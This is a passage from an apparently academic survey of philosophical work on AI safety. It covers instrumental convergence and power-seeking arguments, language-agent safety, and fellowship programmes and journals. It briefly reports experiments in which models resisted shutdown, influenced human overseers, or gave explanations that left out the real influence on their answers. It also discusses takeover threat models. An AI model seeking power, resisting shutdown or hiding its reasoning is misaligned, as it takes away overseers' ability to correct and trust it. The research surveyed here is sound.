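Experiments on language models have begun to test some of this directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently and with fewer cycles, and their choices fitted a utility function better. This supports Bales's view that more capable systems will come closer to maximising expected utility.

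However, the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so the experiment tested consistency better than completeness. A model that picks each outcome in a pair half the time may value them equally or have a preferential gap between them. Only a test with a slightly improved version of one outcome would show which.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, gives contrasting evidence on consistency. It separates errors that a model makes in the same direction every time from errors that vary between attempts. When models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their errors varied, and larger models were not always more consistent. The paper measures errors on tasks rather than preferences between outcomes, so both studies can be right.

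The DReST experiments of 2026 come closest to testing deliberate preferential gaps. They show that engineers can train a language model to behave as if it had such a gap between running times. Petersen's theorems suggest that the gap could survive further training or a long series of trades, but the experiments did not test this.

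## Whether most goals lead to seeking power

Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give an AI that maximised expected utility reason to seek power and resources, so its goals make little difference to whether it is harmless. Two of the 2023 fellows, Gallow and Sharadin, criticised this argument in the AI safety issue.

### From useful means to catastrophe

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) combined the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not determine goals, with the instrumental convergence thesis. The second thesis is that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

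Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it stays on and has more computers. People might switch it off, and they use energy and materials it could use, so it may have reason to get rid of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought reasoning like this gave the outlines of an argument that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a more detailed argument about power, which is useful for almost any goal.

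Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom goes from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent will try to get it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Some people reply that a superintelligent AI could get resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer only partly works, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

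Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument needs the even stronger claim that many AI agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Most people seek some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. In the model, a function D scores each world (a way that things might turn out) by how well it satisfies the agent's desires, and the agent maximises the expected value of D.

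Gallow represents our ignorance by drawing the values of D at random, under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it. The value of one world gives no information about the value of any other.

An agent whose desires are random is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two. For example, it is as likely to prefer continuing to calculate pi as stopping to wipe out humanity.

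A bias appears when there are at least three acts. Suppose one act certainly leads to a single world, and another is equally likely to lead to any of four. The second act's expected utility is the average of four random values, so it will usually be close to the middle. The first act's is a single random value, so it is more often very high or very low. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and P(W₁ if A) is the probability of the first world if the agent chooses act A, then:

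standard deviation of A's expected utility = σ × √(P(W₁ if A)² + P(W₂ if A)² + …)

The spread is σ for the certain act and σ/2 for the uncertain one. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. A random agent therefore favours acts that leave less to chance.

The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

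This bias does not match Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition may find it harder to predict what it will do next. An attempt to wipe out humanity would leave much to chance, because the result would depend on how people responded.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow finds two more biases when one choice leads to another. Suppose one option leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is among the second option's three outcomes three times in four.

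In Gallow's example, an agent sees a different prize each day and must take it or wait for the next. If there are 100 prizes and the agent loses nothing by waiting, it should take the first only if it likes that prize best, which happens one time in a hundred. Agents that make a plan and stick to it and agents that predict their own later choices both have a bias towards more choices, though for different reasons.

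The other bias is towards keeping one's desires, a goal on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. There are three possible results: A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If the values of these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping the old desires leads to the best result two times in three.

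Preserving a goal does not always help an agent achieve it. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, even though pressing it will change that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources. A bias towards having more choices may even conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With at most three rounds, there are four plans: take the safe option in the first, second or third round, or play all three. Three of the four plans start with roulette, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan will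 probably play at least once.

It is also unclear whether an AI would have more choices if there were fewer people. People might take away some of its choices, but they also create decisions for it to make. Even if an AI with random desires were more likely to attack humanity than to take some particular alternative action, an attack could still be very unlikely. Similarly, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

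AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* says Gallow concluded that claims of catastrophe by default are vastly overstated. Gallow's paper concludes more cautiously that the biases it discusses give such claims weak support at best, and that the danger depends on what future AI systems want.

Gallow's random desires also differ from ordinary goals. An AI that wants paperclips will value two worlds about equally if they contain about as many paperclips, but in Gallow's model, two worlds that differ in a single detail can have unrelated values. Resources are useful partly because they serve the same goal in many slightly different situations, and the model leaves this out. The result is a good answer to anyone who argues from complete ignorance about an AI's goals, but a weaker one to anyone who expects AI to have simple, ambitious goals.

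### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow accepts the usual account of a rational agent and calculates what follows. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a more basic part of Bostrom's argument, which Sharadin reconstructs as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Trying to get extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.
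3. Almost any superintelligent agent therefore has an instrumental reason to try to get extreme amounts of resources.

The second premise depends on what "promotes" means, even though it seems obvious. The most natural reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what that likelihood should be compared with.

One suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but this test fails when the action is doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, because the department would consider any message pushy. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

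Another suggestion is to compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Sharadin's counterexample is an academic who wants tenure.

| Plan | Chance of choosing it | Chance of tenure if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish occasionally | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before choosing how often to publish, the academic has about a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing occasionally would lower that chance to 75%, so on this view it works against getting tenure, even though it is far better than never publishing.

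Sharadin solves these problems by making promotion a comparison between two actions. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too. Almost anyone has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this is alarming only if there is nothing else to eat.

Bostrom's second premise now has several versions. One says that having extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this implies danger only if those are an AI's only options. Another compares extreme resources with moderate ones. It would imply danger in many more situations, but it isn't true of every goal. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum.

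On the main alternative account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Counting another grain of sand, for example, promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach. But having a million dollars doesn't by itself make the world any more like one in which you have your gum. This account gives Bostrom even less support, but it also leaves out most of what makes money useful. Its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, so the argument again depends on comparing extreme and moderate resources.

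Calculating pi is an open-ended goal, unlike buying gum, because there are always more digits to calculate. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Even for an open-ended goal, having extreme resources is different from trying to get them. Trying to get them is harder than seeking moderate resources, and failing could be much worse.

The gum example is weaker than it looks, because a very capable AI might use extra resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, much like the paperclip-making AI in Goldstein and Robinson's paper. Whether that gain is worth pursuing depends on the downsides.

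Decision theory also needs no separate account of promotion, because it compares all the available options at once. But Sharadin's point still applies there. Anyone who predicts that an AI will seek extreme resources has to show that this would be its best option, which depends on its goals and what else it could do.

### What remains of the thesis

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, then considers what an agent that maximises expected utility would choose if its utility function were drawn at random. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of values, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

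The answer depends on how much more power one position gives than another.

| How position X compares with position Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | It is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose X |
| X offers more than Y after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose X |
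| X extends Y's range in every direction after relabelling | It is more likely to choose X |

These results support some items on Bostrom's list. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. Information does the same, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

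Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes. Gallow's outcomes are worlds that include which act the agent chose, so doing nothing while alive and being dead always lead to different worlds, and the agent may prefer either. Tarsney's description suits an agent that cares only about results, while Gallow's also covers one that dislikes taking power. Tarsney accepts that such a dislike could make an agent turn down even a large gain in power, but argues that if we know nothing about its preferences, the agent is just as likely to like taking power.

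Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

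| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes (worth 1) and dislikes one (worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome (worth 1) and dislikes three (worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that offers a better chance of the best outcome. Nobody can say which position gives more power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

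The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, no position has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, but may be of little use if it has many strong rivals. The thesis therefore predicts less if AI systems keep each other in check, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped.

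An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, where each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney also responds to Gallow's point that a more likely choice may still be unlikely, arguing that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

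### Training does not draw goals at random

Gallow and Tarsney both use random goals to represent ignorance of an AI's goals. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would be random unless someone designed them carefully, and Tarsney does not claim that real AI goals are close to random. We can learn a good deal about a system's goals from how it was trained, even if training does not fully determine them.

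Thorstad develops this objection against a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between states and collect rewards. They proved that, under certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping more options open. Shutdown is a single state that an agent cannot leave, so most assignments favour avoiding it. This is similar to the count in which three of the four outcomes lie behind the second option.

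Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the outside world has three. By the same count, the best state is in Dreamland nine times in twelve, so most agents would go there. If this reasoning is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it fails because a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine states, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

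The theorem also does not show that an agent could easily have had different values. Thorstad gives the example of someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. This person could also commit many other crimes against her, such as blackmail and murder, so most ways of rearranging the person's values would favour a crime. But having more crimes to choose from does not make a decent person more likely to want to commit one.

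To support the claim that AI can learn decent values, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that it can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but is weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has pointed out the problem.

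Nonrandom goals could also be more likely than random ones to lead to seeking power. Developers train AI to succeed at difficult tasks, and resources help with many of those. Training might therefore favour ambitious goals over modest ones like buying gum.

### Agents with goals in plain words

These arguments depend on advanced AI having goals. Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing goals explains a system's behaviour. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could be a collection of services rather than an agent, but notes that there may still be pressure to build agents.

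In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that people will build agents and argue that language agents are much safer than other kinds. Language agents use a language model to reason about goals and plans stored as sentences. The paper's main example is a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which such agents lived in a simulated town. Each agent recorded what it saw, picked out the memories that mattered, and used them to plan its day. One agent, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day asking its neighbours for votes.

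Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design greatly reduces three problems:

- **Wrong rewards:** engineers once rewarded a system for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would learn to stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to stack the bricks.
- **Wrong lessons from training:** a system that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless.
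- **Unreadable reasons:** people can look up a language agent's goals and plans in its memory, even if they can't understand the neural network that wrote them.

They then revise Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

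| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The final figures depend almost entirely on the size of the reductions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose for illustration. The large reduction divides two of the probabilities by ten, so those two changes alone cut the risk a hundredfold. The estimate also leaves out people who use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, a limit Kirk-Giannini stressed in the reply to Yum's argument about misuse.

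The most serious objection is that the language model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model has no information that its answers control an agent, and that it does not learn while the agent is running. To follow a secret plan, it would have to write the plan into a memory that people can read. A commenter on their forum post noted that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar design and had proposed demanding defences.

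### How the claim looks in 2026

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that agents built on language models would become common. But developers now train many of these models by reinforcement learning on the tasks that agents do, such as programming. Developers also tell the models which tools are available, so a model has plenty of evidence that its answers lead to actions. A plain-language instruction is added to whatever preferences the model has already learned from that training.

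In gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues, a small language model chose to influence its human overseer about half as often after DReST training as after training with the default reward. Both versions received their tasks in words, so putting a task into words did not remove the need to choose the right reward.

The shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues give the claim more support, since a plain instruction was enough for the OpenAI models. But Grok 4 needed a much stronger one, so a model can receive a plainly worded rule and still not prioritize it over its task.

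Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results suggest that the models resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish a task rather than because they had a general drive to survive. This is still a mild form of what Bostrom predicted, because staying on was a means to their goal.

Reading an agent's reasoning is useful but unreliable. In a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, models gave explanations that left out the real influence on their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of the study but were not very worried, partly because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Reading the written reasoning worked best in Cooney and colleagues' tests of lie detectors, but it would probably work less well on a model that left its secret out of its reasoning.

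## Other fellowships and special issues, 2022–2026

The CAIS fellowship recruited only philosophers, paid them to work full time for up to eight months, and let them choose their own topics. Other organisations mixed philosophers with scientists, employed them for several years, or asked for only a few hours of work a week. Philosophy journals published or announced more special issues on AI, though few focus on safety.

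### The PIBBSS summer fellowship

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a research initiative that studies parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in AI, in the hope of making AI safer. Since 2022 it has run a three-month summer fellowship, mostly for PhD students and postdocs in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and philosophy. Most fellows work with a mentor who does research on AI alignment, so their topics probably depend partly on the mentor's interests.

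PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, and paid each fellow $3,000 a month. About five fellows came from formal philosophy or the philosophy of science, which made philosophers the largest group. Before the summer, PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group on AI risk because many fellows knew little about it.

About five fellows, on four projects, worked on agent foundations, the attempt to clarify what agency, optimisation and cognition are. The organisers put this work at 25–30% of the 2022 portfolio. Agent foundations overlaps with formal AI safety but is broader. One team, for example, described goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system (one whose state changes over time according to fixed rules) and posted its progress on the Alignment Forum.

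In their retrospective, the organisers grouped agent foundations with projects on complex systems and on digital minds. This group made up about half of all projects, and about half of the projects in it gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply ideas from other fields to present-day machine learning had more trouble. The organisers say this is because decision theorists and cognitive scientists already ask questions about agency in much the same terms as alignment researchers, so their ideas carry over easily. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to a neural network first has to work out which parts of the two correspond. The machine learning projects that did well mostly had fellows who already knew the subject.

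This may also help explain why so many of the CAIS fellows wrote about preferences and expected utility, where they could use what they already knew. But work on topics that suit philosophers does not necessarily make AI safer. The organisers expected the conceptual work to help mostly indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI will behave and providing a basis for later technical research.

The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and that the programme had a significant effect on 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. They admitted that it was too early to tell whether fellows would stay in the field. Of ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

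The main failure was that too little of the research reached other people. The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have come out sooner. When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the research, the organisers said much of it was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted papers to academic venues, some were continuing their projects, and others had worked mainly to inform their mentor's research. The programme also attracted few people from law, political theory and similar fields.

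### The 2023 cohort

Nora and Dusan (2024) describe in *Retrospective* how they changed the programme the following summer. They accepted 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. For the second half of the programme, everyone worked in a shared office in Prague. Fellows wrote reports at the start, middle and end, and presented their work at a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The typical fellow was now a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc, with about three more years of research experience than in 2022.

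The organisers did not publish a count of philosophers for 2023, but about a third of the fellows worked on recognisably philosophical questions. Erin Cooper asked what it would mean to be justified in trusting an AI system. Eleni Angelou examined the methods researchers use to study language models. George Deane and Giles Howdle considered whether a system might plan more effectively, and start to seek power, by treating itself as having beliefs and intentions.

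Four of the 18 fellows did work that fits the definition of formal AI safety:

- Cecilia Wood modelled an agent that can change its own utility function or its way of making decisions.
- Martín Soto looked for an algorithm for updateless decision-making, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.
- Brady Pelkey connected causal models of an agent's incentives with models of how systems change over time.
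- Tom Ringstrom worked on a mathematical model of how to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour, and of what an agent needs in order to deceive.

Ninell Oldenburg's project is a borderline case. It simulated agents that work out a community's unwritten rules by watching who obeys them and who breaks them.

Wood studied agents that optimise less aggressively than an expected utility maximiser, and asked whether they would stay that way if they could rewrite themselves. Thornley's proposal depends on a similar question, which is whether an agent with incomplete preferences would keep them under similar conditions. One mentor also reported learning a theorem about reflective stability from a fellow. Reflective stability roughly means that an agent would not choose to replace its own way of making decisions. Its weak form is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which means that the agent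 later carries out the plans it makes now.

The algorithm had many of the properties that Soto wanted but lacked some important ones. The project also identified combinations of properties that no algorithm could have.

The easiest result to trace is a paper by Gabriel Weil, a law professor. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Under strict liability, a developer would owe compensation for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, and courts could add punitive damages. Nora and Dusan credit the fellowship with helping Weil move into AI alignment.

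They also write that they were surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to work on AI risk, and thought the programme had changed more careers than in 2022. They give examples, such as fellows who joined safety organisations or taught university courses on the subject, but they don't give a total.

PIBBSS later focused more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Its *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship highlights progress in this area, including work that a mentor called "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". Philosophers could still apply in 2025, by which time PIBBSS had supported around 50 researchers. For 2026, under the new name PrincInt, the organisation offered $4,000 a month and help with housing for a summer in London. It also advertised two-year postdocs in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability.

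### Oxford's Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave philosophers ordinary academic jobs. It opened in 2018 as part of Oxford's philosophy faculty and closed at the end of July 2025. It studied how people can do the most good, and AI was one of its many topics.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave its postdocs much more time than any other programme gave its fellows. GPI's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Philosophy* advertises a four-year, full-time post from September 2023, at £34,308 to £42,155 a year. Applicants needed to have, or be close to finishing, a PhD in philosophy or a related subject. According to GPI's *Vacancies*, which describes the same kind of post a year earlier, postdocs had no teaching duties and spent at least half their time on the institute's research agenda, which they helped to set. GPI's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*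 advertises a senior post at £50,300 to £58,284.

When it closed, the Global Priorities Institute published a list of research by its staff, affiliates and outside contributors to its working papers. The list has about a hundred philosophy papers, including 13 on risks from AI and nine on digital minds. Six of the 13 are formal: Thornley's four papers on shutdown, Bales's paper on exploitation, and Thorstad's criticism of theorems about power-seeking. Most of the other seven are about existential risk, AI takeover or policy.

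The research on shutdown is the traceable result here. The list includes Thornley's first experiments with DReST training, as a paper for the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2025. Thornley drafted the first shutdown paper at CAIS, but was on GPI's staff for the papers that followed. The CAIS fellowship, which lasted a few months in San Francisco, may have started this research, but continuing it took the longer job at GPI.

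GPI was also well represented in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Bales, Thornley and Thorstad wrote their papers for it as GPI staff, and Tarsney had also worked there. Three of these four were not CAIS fellows, so some of the contributors who were not fellows came from an institute that already paid people to think about these questions. The thirteen papers without a fellow are therefore weaker evidence of interest across the profession than they seem.

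Open Philanthropy, which had funded the CAIS fellowship, also recommended two grants to GPI totalling £2,395,000 for its running costs, on top of earlier support. In May 2025 it recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for PIBBSS's fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The growth of these programmes therefore partly reflects Open Philanthropy's priorities.

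### Part-time projects at the Future Impact Group

The Future Impact Group (FIG), which started in 2023, is open to people who cannot leave a job or move to another city. FIG's *Our Fellowship* describes a remote, part-time programme that lasts 12 weeks and takes 5 to 10 hours a week, or at most three weeks of full-time work in total. By the winter 2025 round, FIG was asking for at least eight hours a week, according to its *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*. It does not advertise a stipend, and mainly offers research experience, contacts and supervision by an established researcher.

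One strand of the Future Impact Group's fellowship, "Philosophy for Safe AI", offered 16 projects in spring 2025, nine on the philosophical fundamentals of AI safety and seven on AI sentience. The group invited postgraduates in philosophy, computer science and other subjects, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision theory and game theory, and generalists who could write well.

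Thornley led a project on constructive decision theory. One suggested topic was whether training agents to be impatient could keep them under control, an idea that follows from Thornley's theorem that patient agents will give up more to control their shutdown button. Another was "managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be a good sign rather than because it would have good effects. Such reasoning is part of the problem with an agent that resists shutdown because surviving would be evidence of its own power.

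Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation led four projects, three of them formal. One used causal models of games to define threats and offers, with a plan to test whether AI agents could tell them apart. Such a definition might help in the dispute over whether a shutdown-seeking AI would threaten people. Another aimed to define cooperative intelligence, an agent's ability to work well with others. The third was about which cooperative skills are hard to misuse. An AI that understands people's preferences can use that knowledge to find a fair compromise or to extort them. The ability to send messages seems safer because the recipient can ignore them. The fourth project, with Iason Gabriel, was about inequality between people with better and worse AI agents.

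These three projects and Thornley's make up a quarter of the 16. A project led by Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper was also about decision theory, but it aimed to make AI better at reasoning about the subject. One plan was to collect objections to philosophical arguments, most of them deliberately flawed, label each as good or bad, and train an AI to tell the good from the bad. This plan came closer than anything else in these programmes to addressing Wei Dai's question of how to get AI to do philosophy well. But it depends on reliable labels, and philosophers often disagree about whether an objection is good.

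Some projects labeled "philosophy" had little to do with philosophy. Hendrycks offered places on technical research at CAIS and preferred people who had already published at a leading machine learning conference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was looking for experienced engineers, mainly to hire full time.

The results of the Future Impact Group (FIG) are hard to trace. In another call for applicants, it reports that participants have written blog posts for think tanks, confidential policy memos, and papers under consideration at two large machine learning conferences, but it does not name the papers. Five of the spring 2025 project leads worked at GPI, which closed soon after the round was due to end.

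### Six weeks in London

The London AI and Humanity Project invited philosophers of AI to spend 19 May to 27 June 2025 at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy. According to the institute's *Senior or Junior AI Fellow*, applicants had to be academics or researchers in the philosophy of AI or a closely related field, and the project hoped for a mix of senior and junior fellows. Fellows got a desk but no salary. The project offered a limited number of bursaries towards travel and accommodation, and could house three fellows in a shared flat.

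The project asked applicants for a sample of written work on the philosophy of AI and a description of what they would present, so newcomers to AI could hardly have applied. The fellowship was mainly a chance to meet people. The planned events were lunchtime talks every Tuesday and Thursday, a day with researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, and a conference on responsible AI. *Visiting Fellowship* (Henke, 2025) lists two DeepMind researchers, Julia Haas and Laura Weidinger, among the conference speakers.

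The programme's traceable results are events rather than papers. The call does not mention control, shutdown or decision theory, though fellows could present work on any of them. The programme was for people already in the field, so it could do little to change what philosophers worked on.

### Special issues with other aims

*Philosophical Studies* ran an issue called *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence* at about the same time as its AI safety issue. Normative theory is the study of what people ought to do, believe or value. Unlike the safety issue, this one was meant for papers that use AI to make progress in philosophy itself. The editors were Seth Lazar, Claire Benn and Pamela Robinson, all then at the Australian National University, and Todd Karhu of King's College London. They argued that AI systems have different abilities and limits from people, so theories made for people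 may need revising. Linda Eggert's "Autonomised harming" appeared first, in July 2023. It deals with harm by autonomous systems, which lack the capacity for moral reflection that theories of self-defence usually assume.

Authors could submit only by invitation, but the journal refereed their papers as usual. The collection had eight papers when MINT Lab announced it in March 2024, and later grew to ten. Because the editors chose the contributors, the number of papers is even weaker evidence of wider interest than it would be for an open call. The editors' description covers ethics, metaethics, social epistemology (how people gain knowledge from each other) and action theory, but does not mention decision theory or the control of AI. Robinson, one of the editors, did work on control elsewhere, in the paper on shutdown-seeking AI written with Goldstein.

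A later issue of the same journal is about superintelligent robots. Its editors, John-Stewart Gordon and David Gunkel, extended the deadline to 31 October 2025 (Gordon 2025, *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*). The full call, in 4TU.Ethics' *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, suggests 18 topics under six headings. The control and alignment heading has three topics: keeping robots in line with human values, ways of regulating them, and the role of human oversight. Two other headings concern the robots' rights and whether they could be persons. Formal work would fit within the call, though it is not specifically requested.

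Philosophical Studies' issue on AI companions is further from formal AI safety. Its *Call for Papers* covers what chatbots designed for friendship or romance are, and whether relationships with them raise new ethical problems. It mentions agents only in the question of whether companions are better described as moral agents, fictional characters or computational artefacts. Submissions closed in June 2026, and the editors plan to publish from September 2027.

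In a 2023 call for papers, the University of Illinois Press announced two issues of *American Philosophical Quarterly*, one on the ethics of AI and another on whether AI systems can be genuine moral agents. A moral agent can be responsible for what it does, which is different from having preferences that a decision theorist can model. The ethics theme grew into three issues, the first of which covers medicine, fair algorithms and emotional AI, according to the press.

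### A journal for the philosophy of AI

By 2025, Löhr and Vincent Müller, a critic of the usual argument for existential risk, had founded *Philosophy of AI*, a journal for the whole subject. In the editorial to the first volume, Löhr writes that existing journals also covered either topics other than AI or disciplines other than philosophy. The new journal is free for readers and authors.

Seven of the eleven papers in that volume are about existential risk. Six of them form a single debate, which starts from "AI Survival Stories" by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. All three had also written for the AI safety issue. Their article breaks the case for catastrophe into two premises:

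1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

A survival story is a way for one of these premises to be false. The first could be false if progress stalled or governments banned the most powerful systems. The second could be false if such systems had harmless goals, or if people could reliably stop the dangerous ones.

The division also shows how to estimate the risk. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 80%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity:

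risk = 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

Two people can reach the same figure for opposite reasons. Someone who gives the first premise 25% and the second 80% also gets 20%, but expects to be saved by limits on AI's power rather than by its good behaviour. This person has more reason to support a ban, if a ban is what makes the first premise unlikely, while the other has more reason to invest in alignment.

Four commentaries follow. Rory Svarc defends alignment, and Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred consider how automation could help to protect humanity. Leonard Dung discusses how to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and Kate Vredenburgh brings in the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even when they are unsure it will happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, answer each of them in a reply published on 25 December 2025. This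 format lets critics and authors respond to each other directly, as the forums did for Thornley's post on coherence, but in a refereed journal.

In the seventh paper, Andrea Sauchelli asks what counts as human survival. If future AI systems were part of "us", or our legitimate successors, the end of the human species might not be the catastrophe that the other papers assume it is.

None of the eleven papers appears to be formal. The survival stories still depend on questions that the formal papers address, because the second premise is more plausible if powerful AI would seek more power and resist shutdown. The remaining four papers are about responsibility for decisions made with AI and whether a language model's words refer to things in the world.

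### The programmes compared

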